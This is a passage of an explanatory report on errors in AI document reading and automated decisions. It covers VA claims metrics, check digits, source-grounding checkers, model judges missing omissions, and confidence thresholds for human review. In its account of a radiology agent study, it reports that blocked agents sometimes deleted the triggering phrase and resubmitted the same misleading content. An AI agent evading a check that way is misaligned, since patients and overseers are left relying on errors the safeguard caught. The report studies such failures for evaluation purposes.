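|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-collection errors | Failures to gather necessary evidence | Only claims that veterans appealed | About 66,000 in 2021, over 329,000 in 2026 |
| Return rate | Decisions sent back for more evidence and a new decision | Only claims that went to a higher-level review | 23% in 2021, 35% in 2026 |
| Issue-based accuracy | Medical conditions decided correctly | A sample of approved and denied claims | About 94% in April 2026 |
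| Claim-based accuracy | Claims with every condition decided correctly | Claims counted as a whole | 83.31% in 2026 |

The two accuracy figures are compatible because a claim can include several conditions. If each condition has a 94% chance of being right, independently of the others, a claim with three conditions has a 0.94^3, or 83%, chance of being entirely right. Likewise, in the running example, 99% of fields are correct but only about 82% of applications are free of errors. Sandra Flint, another VA official, defended the issue-based score because it shows where the problems lie, whereas under the claim-based score one mistake makes the whole claim count as wrong. That is a good reason for managers to use the issue-based score, but a veteran would probably care more about the claim-based one, because one wrongly denied condition can mean losing part of the payment.

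Slaven's explanation accounts for much of the rise in recorded errors. The VA records these errors only when a veteran appeals, so more appeals reveal more errors even if the quality of its work doesn't change. He said veterans took four times as many denials to higher-level review in 2026 as in 2020. Four times 66,000 is 264,000, about 80% of the 2026 total. This calculation is rough because the two series begin in different years.

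A rise in appeals does not by itself explain why the return rate rose from 23% to 35%. If four times as many veterans appealed, with claims like the earlier ones, reviewers would send back four times as many and the rate would stay at 23%. Slaven did not address this point when The Beam put it to him.

The return rate could still rise without any decline in the VA's work, because veterans choose whether to appeal. Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims in one year and gets 10,000 wrong, so its accuracy is 90%. If 10,000 people appeal and 2,300 of them have a wrong decision, its return rate is 23%. In a later year it gets only 6,000 of 100,000 wrong, but because of better legal advice, 3,500 of the 10,000 people who appeal have a wrong decision. Accuracy has improved to 94%, while the return rate has risen to 35%. These numbers are invented, apart from the three that match the VA's, but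 Devlin and her critics could both be quoting correct figures in the same way.

The two sets of figures also measure different failures, since a rater can decide correctly despite a missing record or wrongly with a complete file. The mix of claims changed too. In August 2022 Congress extended benefits to veterans exposed to burn pits and other toxic substances, which brought in many new claims for conditions the VA had not previously covered. If these claims were harder to decide, they could have raised the return rate with or without the tool.

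The totals cannot show whether the tool caused the increase, because the VA does not separate automated errors from human ones. Comparing the claims the tool handled with the rest would not show this either. According to a presentation published by SOCOM, the US military's special operations command, the tool skips claims with no service treatment records on file and claims for a condition that the VA has already denied. The claims it handles are therefore probably easier, and even a poor tool might have a lower error rate on them than staff have on the others.

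The VA's gradual rollout of the tool made a fairer test possible. The VA began at one office, in Boise, with claims for a single condition, and by January 2023 had expanded to eight offices and 56 more diagnostic codes. For a while, some offices processed a given condition with the tool and others without it. If reviewers had checked random samples of similar claims from both groups, without knowing which were automated, a consistent difference would have been good evidence for or against the tool. Neither side has cited such a comparison. When VA OIG looked in 2023, the VA's ordinary quality reviewers had checked the decisions in only 3 of 183 automated blood pressure claims.

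The Board's decisions and the 2023 samples show that the tool has caused some errors, but the published figures do not show how many of the 329,000 it caused. Slaven's statement that there is "no evidence" of the tool causing errors is therefore too strong. So is the claim by John Niles, a lawyer for veterans, that there can be "no doubt" that it contributed to the rise in duty-to-assist errors.

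### How far each error travelled

In the asylum pilot, the specialists stopped the errors they found before any official saw them. In the other cases, someone acted on the wrong output.

| Case | Who relied on the output | Furthest known point | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum summaries | Nobody, for the 9% removed in the pilot | Specialists' check; unknown since April 2026 | Specialists reviewed every summary |
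| Ship's cargo | Military commanders | Aircraft in the air, boarding teams preparing | Officials re-examined the report |
| London patient | The doctor's practice and probably the screening service | Medical record and a letter to the patient | A nurse asked the patient |
| ICE résumés | Staff who assigned training | Recruits working in field offices | Unknown; staff then read the résumés |
| VA claims | Claims raters | Denied or reduced benefits | Reviewers opened the file after an appeal |

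The errors that got furthest were not necessarily the most dangerous. The false cargo report came within one step of action against the ship, which could have led to a clash with China. The errors in VA claims reached a decision, but the VA can reverse a denial and pay the veteran later. Delay still matters to someone who cannot work, and a veteran who does not appeal may never get the money.

Luck played a large part in some of these discoveries. The patient already had a blood test booked for the day after he opened his letter, and the nurse asked the right question. It is not publicly known why officials looked again at the cargo report when they did. The only check known to have covered every output was in the asylum pilot, and the Home Office has not confirmed that the check still takes place.

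The person an error concerns can often recognise it most easily. The London patient knew he did not have diabetes, and a veteran may know a record is missing. But asylum applicants never see the summary, and nobody asks a ship's crew about an intelligence report. The ICE recruits knew their work history, but they may not have known why they were on the shorter course, and they had little reason to complain about it.

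The VA's figures have a similar problem. Appeals reveal wrongful denials much more often than wrongful payments, because a veteran who was paid in error has no reason to appeal. Only a random sample of all decisions would show both kinds of error.

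## Automated checks: rules, source links and second models

In four of the five cases, somebody had already acted on the wrong output when the error was found. Software can check every field before anyone acts on it, at little cost. An office can apply fixed rules, link each value to its place in the document, or have a second model check the first. The errors each method catches depend on what it compares the output with.

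### Formats, ranges, totals and registers

A rule tests a value without reading the document again. A format rule rejects 31 February as a date of birth, and a range rule might flag an insulin dose of 160 units. Both would accept Mr Adler's misread dose, because 10 units is an ordinary amount. Document readers tend to replace unusual values with ordinary ones, so these rules often miss such errors.

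Totals are a stronger test because they depend on several values. Hsu and colleagues' system read a handwritten total of 16 as 10. Software that added up the part scores would have caught this error, provided the system had read those scores correctly. But if the model calculates the total itself, a misread part score produces a wrong total that matches the part scores, so the check misses the error.

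Researchers have long used similar rules to check published science. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. A program called statcheck recalculates statistical results from other numbers in the same paper. Across roughly 250,000 results, it found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. The GRIM test looks for averages that are impossible given the number of people. If 20 people each give a whole-number score, the average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so the test would catch a reported average of 3.48 but miss a wrong average of 3.50.

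Checking a value against a register uses information from outside the document. An address register would probably have rejected "456 Care Road, Health City" in the London patient's record. A pharmacy record that gives Mr Adler's prescription as 16 units would expose the misread 10. But a year-old record that lists 10 units would confirm the wrong dose and reject the right one. A wrong reference number can also match a real person, just as the document numbers in the Pilsudski archive matched unrelated page scans.

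### The passport check digit

Some documents carry a check digit, included only to expose misreadings. *Specifications Common to all MRTDs*, the standard for machine-readable travel documents from the UN aviation agency ICAO, sets the rule for passports. Letters count from 10 for A to 35 for Z, and the filler symbol "<" counts as 0. Software multiplies the characters of the passport number by 7, 3 and 1 in turn, adds the products and divides the sum by 10. The remainder is the check digit, which the issuing country prints after the number.

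For the number L898902C3, the calculation is:

| Character | L | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | C | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 21 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 147 | 24 | 9 | 56 | 27 | 0 | 14 | 36 | 3 |

The products add up to 316, so the check digit is 6.

If a document reader misreads the first 8 as a 3, that product falls from 24 to 9 and the sum to 301. The remainder is now 1, which does not match the printed 6, so the software rejects the number. The rule catches every error that replaces one digit with another, because two digits differ by at most 9, and multiplying such a difference by 7, 3 or 1 never gives a multiple of 10.

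However, an A read as 0 passes. Because A counts as 10, the misreading lowers the sum by 70, 30 or 10, depending on its position, and the remainder stays the same. The rule also misses confusion between any two characters whose values differ by 10, 20 or 30, including G read as 6 and S read as 8. In the example, reading the L as a 1 would lower the sum by 140, from 316 to 176, and the remainder would still be 6. Several of these pairs look alike, so the gap is more serious than it would be if misreadings were random. If the country always starts its passport numbers with a letter, a format rule would close part of the gap.

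The check digit also misses a swap of two neighbouring digits that differ by five, such as 1 and 6. An invented number with a random check digit has a one-in-ten chance of passing. The standard applies check digits only to specified numerical items such as the passport number, so they do not detect a changed surname.

International bank account numbers use a stronger scheme. An office could add check digits to its own case numbers, but not to a dose that a doctor has written by hand. A form could ask for the dose in both figures and words, as a cheque does for the amount, and software could compare the two.

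### Source links and values from the wrong place

A document reader can return each value with its page and position, which researchers call grounding. Software can then crop that part of the scan for a reviewer or test whether the value appears there. This exposes the invented emergency contact on Mr Adler's form, because the system has no place to link it to. The test has to use the scan because the model's own transcript would repeat any misreading.

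Even with a correct transcript, a value that appears in the file can be the wrong one. In October 2026, Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how common such errors were in papers written by AI research agents, using papers from a public benchmark that keeps all the agents' result files. They labelled 256 numbers by hand, of which 211 were reported results. Of those 211, 53 did not have the right source.

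Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 6 were missing from the agent's files. The other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, an error labelled "wrong source". One paper, for example, reported 1.57 as a multiplier when it was a time in seconds. The researchers had deliberately sampled some kinds of numbers more than others, and after weighting to account for this, wrong-source errors made up 81% of unsupported numbers. The original labels may have slightly undercounted these errors, because when the main annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the first labels, every change was towards "wrong source".

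A test that only checks whether a number appears anywhere in the files accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, partly because of coincidental matches. When the researchers created false numbers by slightly altering the last digits, 88% of those also matched something in the files. Such files can contain thousands of numbers, so the test would do better on a one-page letter, but it might do nearly as badly on a long medical record.

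The researchers' own checker also compares the words around each number. If C is the set of words around the reported number and E the set around a matching number in the files, the score is

|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

The top line counts the words the two sets share, and the bottom line reduces the score when the sets are large. Suppose the field on Mr Adler's form has the words "insulin", "dose", "units" and "evening", and the wrong value of 10 matches two places in his file. A sentence about a 10 mg tablet taken each morning shares no words with the field and scores 0. Last year's letter has "takes", "units", "insulin" and "evening". It shares three words out of five in total, so it scores 3 / (√5 × √4), or 0.67, above the checker's threshold of 0.12. The score rules out the tablet but not the old letter, so the office would need a separate rule that accepts only the most recent letter.

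The checker then scores up to ten false numbers close to the reported one and certifies the reported number only if it scores better than all of them. Of the 211 numbers, it certified 85, and 78 of those (92%) had the right source, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%. (A 95% confidence interval is, loosely, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.) Most of this precision came from comparing words. The false numbers guard against coincidence by cutting the share of made-up values that the checker would certify from 18.9% to 1.3%.

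After weighting, the checker certified only about a quarter of the numbers. In the two samples, 57% and 72% of the numbers it declined to certify did have the right source, so an office that treated "not verified" as "false" would doubt more applicants wrongly than rightly. The checker also skips whole numbers, which include most doses and case numbers, so it would need changes before an office could use it.

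By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same passages, accepted 95% of the correctly sourced numbers but also 19 of the 47 from the wrong source. Among the numbers not used for tuning, the two methods agreed in accepting 52, and 51 of those were right.

### Two readers that agree

Agreement is good evidence in that case because the two methods work so differently. Two language models that read the same scan are much less independent. In the earlier example of the blurred dose, a second model trained on similar documents would use similar evidence in a similar way and also write 10. Running the first model again would add even less evidence.

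The number of errors on which two readers agree is

N × p × P(second wrong | first wrong) × P(same wrong value | both wrong).

In the running example, the first model misreads N × p = 2,000 fields. If the second model also has an error rate of 1% and its errors are independent, it misreads about 20 of those fields, so the two agree on a wrong value in at most about 20. But suppose both models tend to misread the same faint scans. If the second misreads half of the 2,000 fields and gives the same wrong value in 60% of those, the two agree on 600 errors. Comparing their outputs would still expose the other 1,400, but the 600 would look confirmed.

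Evidence from tasks other than document reading suggests that language models share errors to about this degree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly. In one set of results they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance, and in another they did so 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often, as did more accurate models, so buying two of the best systems does not make their errors independent.

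One tendency that models share when reading is to correct unusual text, as described earlier. *VisualOverload* (2025) found this particularly common in languages other than English and in non-Latin scripts. A traditional OCR program is a more independent second reader. On ordinary scans, the vision-language models that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested sometimes repeated text, inserted formatting code or switched to the wrong script, while the traditional programs did not. But traditional programs make many errors on handwriting, so staff would have to resolve many disagreements. No second reader helps if the scan itself is wrong, as with the Xerox machines.

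Agreement between models still has some value. Hobbs and Hinson had two commercial models judge 29,320 claims against source documents. Each model alone missed about a third of the unsupported claims, but of the 20% of claims that both confidently accepted, 98.7% were supported. These may have been the easier claims, and the models were judging text rather than reading scans.

Combining more models added little. Hobbs and Hinson's full system, which added a third model, scored 80.0 on a sample of 2,992 claims, compared with 79.6 for the third model alone. The score is the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught. The interval for the difference is −0.7 to 1.4 points, so the combination may be slightly better or slightly worse. Both researchers work for the company that makes the system, so they have no obvious reason to understate its advantage.

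### Six agents in a simulated radiology department

Few experiments have compared rules and a model checker on the same administrative work. In one, *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, November 2026), AI agents completed three kinds of record for invented patients: who had been told about a finding, what a cancer meeting needed to know, and whether a follow-up scan had taken place. All the documents were in German and available as text, so the agents did not have to read scanned pages.

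Three radiologists agreed on the correct handling of 48 cases. Of these, 43 also had a second version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. In one of these second versions, a transfer letter gave the wrong side of the chest for a collapsed lung. Six agents from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, worked through all 91 versions under each of three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 attempts, or episodes.

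The first level checked only basics such as permissions, input formats and whether the patient matched. The second level added 11 fixed rules, for example that a cited report must exist and be the current version. The third level added a model checker, Gemma-4-31B, which compared each proposed entry with the sources. When the rules or the checker blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise it twice.

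The researchers counted episodes with at least one high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect the patient's care.

| Protection | Episodes with a high-severity error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 12.7% to 26.2% |
| Rules | 16.7% | 11.0% to 22.3% |
| Rules and model checker | 13.2% | 8.0% to 18.4% |

The three intervals overlap widely, mainly because some cases were much harder than others. Every case went through all three levels, so measuring the change within each case is a fairer test.

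| Change | Difference in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding rules | −2.8 | −6.1 to 0.5 |
| Adding the checker to the rules | −3.5 | −6.3 to −0.7 |
| Adding both | −6.2 | −9.5 to −3.0 |

The interval for the rules includes zero, so they may have prevented anywhere from none to about six high-severity errors per 100 episodes. In the cases without a misleading document, their interval was −6.7 to −0.3, which suggests they help with ordinary mistakes. The evidence for the checker is stronger, and together the two probably removed about a third of the errors. But the researchers describe these figures, all averages over the six agents, as exploratory. Every interval for an individual agent included zero, so an office could not conclude from this experiment that the checker would help the particular model it uses.

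The choice of agent mattered more than the choice of protection. With permissions as the only protection, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a high-severity error in 7.3% of episodes and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%. Sonnet may have had a small advantage because the researchers used another Claude model to draft the ideas for the cases.

Even with both protections in place, 17.4% of episodes with a misleading document ended in a high-severity error. The agents opened the document in 83% of these episodes, whether or not an error followed, and 58% of the wrong statements cited it as their source. For those statements, a source link would have led a reviewer to a real passage that supported the error. The experiment also gives a reason to distrust agreement, because with permissions only, all six agents made a high-severity error in three of the 48 cases.

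A high-severity error remained in 24% of the episodes in which the system correctly blocked an entry. Sometimes the agent removed the phrase that had caused the block and resubmitted the same misleading content. When the rules and checker were used together, about two-thirds of the 595 blocks were unnecessary, or roughly three unnecessary blocks for every four episodes. This mattered little in the experiment because the agents did the revising. In an office where each block goes to a person, unnecessary blocks could use up much of the time that the agent saves.

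The researchers also tried a larger checker with two of the agents. It did not reduce errors further, but the interval of −4.3 to 8.4 points is too wide for this result to be conclusive.

### Why model judges miss omissions

Model checkers have more trouble with omissions than with wrong statements. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues measured this with 495 pairs of clinical notes. In each pair, one note was complete and the other had a single planted error, which was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or changed fact in 202. A model judge read each note with the transcript of the consultation.

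The main measure was how often the judge scored the flawed note lower than the complete version of the same note, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of the judge ranked 79% to 94% of pairs correctly when the error was an addition or change, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. An office has no complete version to compare a note with, and the judge did worse on single notes. The best of the versions that gave a score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones.

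The researchers tried five remedies.

| Remedy | Change in omission pairs ranked correctly | Effect on single notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | +5 points on average | More flags, but on complete notes too |
| Ask for a score instead of yes or no | +5 points on average | Fewer flags of both kinds |
| Ask eight times and combine the answers | +4 points on average | Still no usable detection |
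| Add an instruction to report omissions | +5 points | Flagged 26% of omissions instead of 13%, with 12% false alarms |
| Let software rewrite the prompt | −2 and +0.4 points in two tests | No gain on new notes |

The added instruction came closest to working, since it doubled detection without raising false alarms. It still failed because it flagged more than 10% of complete notes, the researchers' limit for a usable judge. A judge built on a second family of models did somewhat better on single notes, flagging about 20% of omissions with under 4% false alarms, but it was still much better at finding additions and changes than omissions.

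Fox and colleagues attribute the failures to omissions leaving no statement to check. In a separate study they cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to models.

Giving the judge specific facts to look for in the note helped. One method first has a model list the important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then checks whether the note contains each one. For Mr Adler's letter, the list would include his daughter's departure and the scan he needs by the end of June. This method flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that told the model to do the same thing flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of complete notes. The rewriting software had produced that prompt during its unsuccessful search, but the prompt worked only when the researchers later let the model reason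 more before answering.

If 1,000 of 10,000 summaries omitted something important, the first method would, at these rates, catch 246 of them and wrongly flag 243 complete summaries. The single prompt would catch 369 and wrongly flag 558. Either would miss most of the omissions. Both methods also did badly when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, and their thresholds needed resetting for notes from real AI scribes. Omissions are easier to check for in a form because the office already knows which items it expects and does not need a model to list them.

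Specific questions improved a model checker in another setting too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a checker for AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. Two earlier checkers wrongly passed at least 45% and 22% of failed tasks, while the new one passed almost none. It writes its criteria before it sees what the agent did, then looks for the screenshots relevant to each criterion. When one request covered both steps, the model adapted the criteria to whatever the agent had done. The researchers credit the checker's design for the improvement, but it also used a more recent model than the other two, which may account for part of the gain.

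### From 2,000 errors to 1,500

The running example assumes that automated checks stop a quarter of the misread fields, so a = 0.25 and

2,000 × (1 − 0.25) = 1,500

errors remain. No study has measured this share for document readers in an office. The nearest comparison is the radiology experiment, where rules and checker together removed about a third of the high-severity errors, with a range of roughly 15% to 49%. Values of a in that range would leave between about 1,020 and 1,700 errors. The agents in that experiment mostly misjudged text that they could read perfectly well, however, so the true share for misread scans could lie outside the range.

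An office can't simply add together the shares of errors that separate checks catch. If rules catch 15% of the errors and a second model catches 15%, together they catch 30% only if they never catch the same ones. The checks will also stop some correct fields. If two-thirds of the stops were unnecessary, as in the radiology experiment, stopping 500 errors would mean stopping about 1,000 correct fields.

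Many of the remaining 1,500 errors will be ordinary values in the right format, like Mr Adler's 10 units, and a real passage in the file will seem to support each one.

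## Confidence thresholds that decide which fields a person sees

After the automated checks, the office in the running example still has 1,500 misread fields among about 200,000, and nothing distinguishes them from the correct ones. To spare staff from rereading every field, many systems give each value a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The office accepts a value without review if its score reaches a threshold and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. A reviewer will see Mr Adler's misread insulin dose only if it scores below the threshold.

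### Where the scores come from

The easiest score to get is the model's stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that it is prompted to write beside each value. Some commercial models also report token probabilities, which show how likely each piece of the output text was according to the model. An office can also run the model on a document several times and count how often it gives the same value. Other scores are based on the page, such as how sharp the scan is around the value, whether a traditional OCR program reads the same characters there, or whether the value has a source link.

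Researchers compare confidence scores using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct field scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, and Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, both tested scores on DocILE, a public collection of business invoices. Kumar works for Perfios Software Solutions, and Jin and colleagues work for the Singapore bank OCBC.

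| Score | AUROC, Kumar | AUROC, Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.70 to 0.74 |
| Average token probability | 0.71 | – |
| Agreement between five readings | 0.74 | 0.66 to 0.73 |
| Token probabilities, with a trained classifier | 0.88 | – |
| OCR measurements, with a trained classifier | 0.90 | – |
| All signals combined | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The first three scores in the table come directly from the model, and none separates right from wrong fields well. Kumar argues that OCR measurements work better because extraction errors come from the document rather than the model. The table gives little support for this, because most of the gain came from training a classifier on 1,072 labelled fields, which raised the result for token probabilities from 0.71 to 0.88. The test set had only about 71 wrong fields, too few to distinguish 0.88 from 0.90.

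Combining different kinds of evidence seems to help. Kumar's system reads each document with two prompts, one that names every field to extract and one that requests a list of what the document contains. A model might invent an emergency contact for Mr Adler, who left that field blank, if the prompt names the field. It would be less likely to do so when listing what is on the form, and the mismatch would lower the score. Jin and colleagues also score whether a value sits where that field usually appears on similar documents. In one of their examples, Gemini gave the time stamp of a printout as an invoice's issue date with a stated confidence of 94%, but the combined score was 8%.

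### Why repetition misses a consistent misreading

In the earlier example of the blurred dose, the model gave 10 units a probability of 62.5% and 16 units a probability of 37.5%. If it read the form five times and drew each answer at random from those probabilities, 16 would appear at least once about 90% of the time, and the dose would go to a reviewer because the answers disagreed.

But suppose the wording favoured 10 by fifty to one, because nearly every dose in the training documents was 10. The marks on the page still favour 16 by three to one, so the combined odds are 50 to 3 in favour of 10, a probability of about 94%. All five readings would then agree on 10 about three-quarters of the time, giving the wrong dose the same top score as a correctly read one.

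In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Meituan, studied errors that small and mid-sized models repeat when asked the same trivia or science question again. They drew 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 matched the original answer. A score based on agreement between answers had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. The low figures follow partly from the definition, since an error that never varies always gets the best agreement score.

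Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If document readers behave the same way, which the study did not test, repeated readings will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

A different model is more likely to expose these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The 42% and 60% figures in the previous section are higher mainly because they cover only questions that both models got wrong.

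### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

Scores are calibrated if they match actual accuracy, so that about 90% of the fields scored 0.9 are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups fields by score and averages the gap between score and accuracy. But if the document reader in the running example gave every field a score of 0.99, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, and its scores wouldn't help anyone choose which fields to review.

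Kumar's combined score ranked fields well but differed from actual accuracy by 0.20 on average. Rescaling it on labelled data cut the gap to 0.03 and hardly changed the ranking. An office that sets its threshold from labelled data needs only a good ranking, while one that takes a score of 0.95 to mean a 5% chance of error also needs calibration.

Two numbers describe the result of applying a threshold:

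coverage = accepted fields / all fields

selective risk = wrong accepted fields / accepted fields.

Neither selective risk (the error rate among fields accepted without review) nor coverage (the share of fields accepted this way) is very informative alone. A system that accepts only the easiest field in every thousand can have a selective risk close to zero while saving almost no work.

An overall selective risk can also hide a high error rate in the fields that matter most. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes separate limits for critical fields such as amounts and identifiers, so that good results elsewhere cannot make up for errors there. The paper is a framework by an independent researcher and presents no new test data. For home nursing, doses and allergies would be obvious candidates for separate limits. Lonkar also distinguishes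 a missing score from a score of zero and asks for a written policy on handling missing scores. This matters for omissions, because an allergy that the model left out has no value to score.

### The add-one rule

To set a threshold, an office needs labelled data, meaning fields whose correct values people have already established. A widely used method, the add-one rule, takes the lowest threshold at which

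(1 + wrong accepted fields) / (1 + accepted fields) ≤ target.

The lowest passing threshold accepts the most fields. If none passes, everything goes to a reviewer. Suppose an office has 1,000 labelled fields and a target of 5%:

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Add-one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 210 | 4 | 5/211 = 2.4% |
| 0.90 | 360 | 11 | 12/361 = 3.3% |
| 0.85 | 500 | 24 | 25/501 = 4.99% |
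| 0.80 | 610 | 42 | 43/611 = 7.0% |

The office would choose 0.85, which gives 50% coverage. One more error among the 500 would have raised the estimate to 26/501, or 5.2%, and ruled that threshold out.

The added one stands for the next field to arrive, which is assumed to be wrong. It makes little difference with 500 fields but prevents overconfidence when there are only a few. With ten accepted fields and no errors, the estimate is 1/11, or 9%, which exceeds the 5% target. The smallest set that can pass is 19 fields with no errors.

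### An average and a guarantee

If the new fields are like the labelled ones, the rule keeps the selective risk at or below the target on average across many possible labelled samples, but an office has only one sample. If the true error rate among the accepted fields were exactly 5%, a sample of 500 would contain 24 errors or fewer about 47% of the time. At a true rate of 6%, this would still happen about 15% of the time, so the office could pass the test and still be above its target.

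A guarantee limits how often a labelled sample would lead the office to choose a threshold that breaks its target. For example, a guarantee that the selective risk is at most 5% with 90% confidence means that this would happen with no more than one sample in ten. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the office could then allow only 18 errors in 500, not 24. If it tries several thresholds and keeps the best, the limit must be stricter still, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

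Both calculations assume that errors occur independently. Fields on the same form often go wrong together, for instance when a column is misaligned or a page is badly creased. Statisticians measure the consequence with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an estimate. With m fields per form and a correlation of ρ between errors on the same form, it is roughly

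1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

For forms with 20 fields, a correlation of only 0.05 gives a design effect of about 2. The 500 labelled fields then provide as much information as 250 independent ones, and the office could allow only about 14 errors.

### Three failures on shop receipts

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, August 2026) reports a test of the add-one rule on real output from a language model. Gurram, who works for the company Zasti AI, used Claude Sonnet 5 to extract 13,859 fields from 800 receipts in a public collection called CORD, and 49.0% of the fields were right. The model received text from an OCR program, not the images, so the test does not cover a language model misreading a blurred digit. Gurram randomly split the receipts in half 40 times, each time setting the threshold on one half for a target selective risk of 10% and measuring the selective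 risk on the other. The figures for the three failures come partly from an earlier set of 6,901 fields from the same collection.

The first failure came from clustering in the labelled data, which had a design effect between 1.84 and 2.45 and so held about as much information as half as many independent fields. Selective risk averaged 10.5%, only slightly above the target, but it exceeded the target in half of the splits. When the rule also set separate thresholds for many small groups of fields, the risk rose to 12.2% and exceeded the target in 78% of the splits.

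An office needs labelled fields to train a score and to set a threshold, and using the same fields for both caused a bigger problem. A flexible scoring model partly memorises the fields it trained on, so its scores separate right from wrong better on those fields than on new ones, and a threshold set on them is too low. Reusing the fields gave a coverage of 41.6%, but the selective risk was 12.7% and 95% of the splits missed the target. With separate fields, coverage fell to 26.6% and the risk to 9.2%. The problem barely affected a simple formula with five inputs, so an office might notice it only after moving to a more powerful scoring model.

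The remaining failure involved tied scores. A program that tested whether the source text supported each value had stopped working partway through and recorded a zero for every field. This reduced the number of distinct combined scores from 1,702 to 257, and hundreds of fields tied for the highest scores. Because a threshold has to accept or reject tied fields together, the smallest group it could accept had 245 fields. That group had an error rate of 11.4%, so no threshold met the target. Gurram confirmed the cause by setting the program's output to zero in intact data, which reduced the coverage possible under a guarantee from 3.0% to 0.1%.

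Tied scores are the least dangerous of these problems, because they send too much work to reviewers but do not let extra errors through. Ties are also likely, since Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 13 different values for its stated confidence, and five repeated readings can produce only six levels of agreement.

### Coverage of 31.8% or 6.0%

After correcting these faults, Gurram measured how much each kind of assurance reduces coverage. The target was again 10%, and the guarantees hold with 90% confidence.

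| What the method controls | Coverage | Selective risk | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average only | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| A guarantee, treating fields as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, adjusted for the design effect | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| A guarantee, treating documents as independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

The 31.8% is accurate as an average, but an office that used this method once would have had nearly an even chance of exceeding its target. The 6.0% rests on the assumption that fits the data best, since separate receipts are much closer to independent than fields on one receipt. The method behind the 6.0% would leave reviewers with 94% of the fields. It accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 splits and about 11% of fields in the others. It also controls the average error rate per document, which is a slightly different measure.

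The rows differ in more than their level of certainty. The 31.8% came from a more powerful scoring model than the one used for the other rows, and the drop to 6.0% is partly due to the small number of documents. With many thousands of labelled forms, a national agency could probably get a guarantee at much higher coverage.

Labelling mistakes also affect these results. Three people rechecked 149 accepted fields and found 2 errors, or 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 4.8%. Gurram attributes the gap to the automatic labelling, because 21% of the receipt fields it marked as wrong were right. Removing 21% of the errors evenly would only lower a risk of 9.7% to about 7.7%, so the mislabelled fields must have been concentrated among those the system accepted. This is plausible because a correct value mislabelled as wrong would often get a high score.

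### The claim of 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage

In June 2026, two months before Gurram's results, Kumar reported 99.1% accuracy when accepting the highest-scoring 80% of invoice fields. The system used GPT-4o, and the test set had 267 fields, of which 73.3% were correct before selection.

These figures cannot all be correct. About 196 of the 267 fields were right, and 80% coverage means accepting about 214. Even if the confidence score ranked every correct field above every wrong one, about 18 of the accepted fields would be wrong, which limits the accuracy to about 92%. The abstract gives the 99.1% for the "top confidence band", so that figure may describe a smaller group of fields.

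The same limit applies to any system. The correct fields it accepts cannot outnumber all the correct fields, so

coverage ≤ share of fields right before selection / (1 − selective risk).

The table compares reported coverage with this limit. The two rows for Jin and colleagues use Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite alone.

| Test | Right before selection | Selective risk | Reported coverage | Highest possible |
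|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurram, receipts | 49.0% | 9.6% | 31.8% | 54% |
| Jin and colleagues, real invoices | 53.8% | up to 10% | 42.6% | 60% |
| Jin and colleagues, synthetic invoices | 63.9% | up to 10% | 70.5% | 71% |
| Kumar, real invoices | 73.3% | 0.9% | 80% | 74% |

Much of the difference in coverage therefore comes from how many fields were right to begin with, and the rest comes from how well the score ranks them. On synthetic invoices, which are clean and follow fixed templates, the score came close to the limit. On real invoices, using a second model to choose between conflicting values raised coverage to 49%, but coverage fell to 28% at a target of 5%. With stated confidence or repeated readings alone, Jin and colleagues could accept no more than 7% of fields at a 10% target in any of their three collections.

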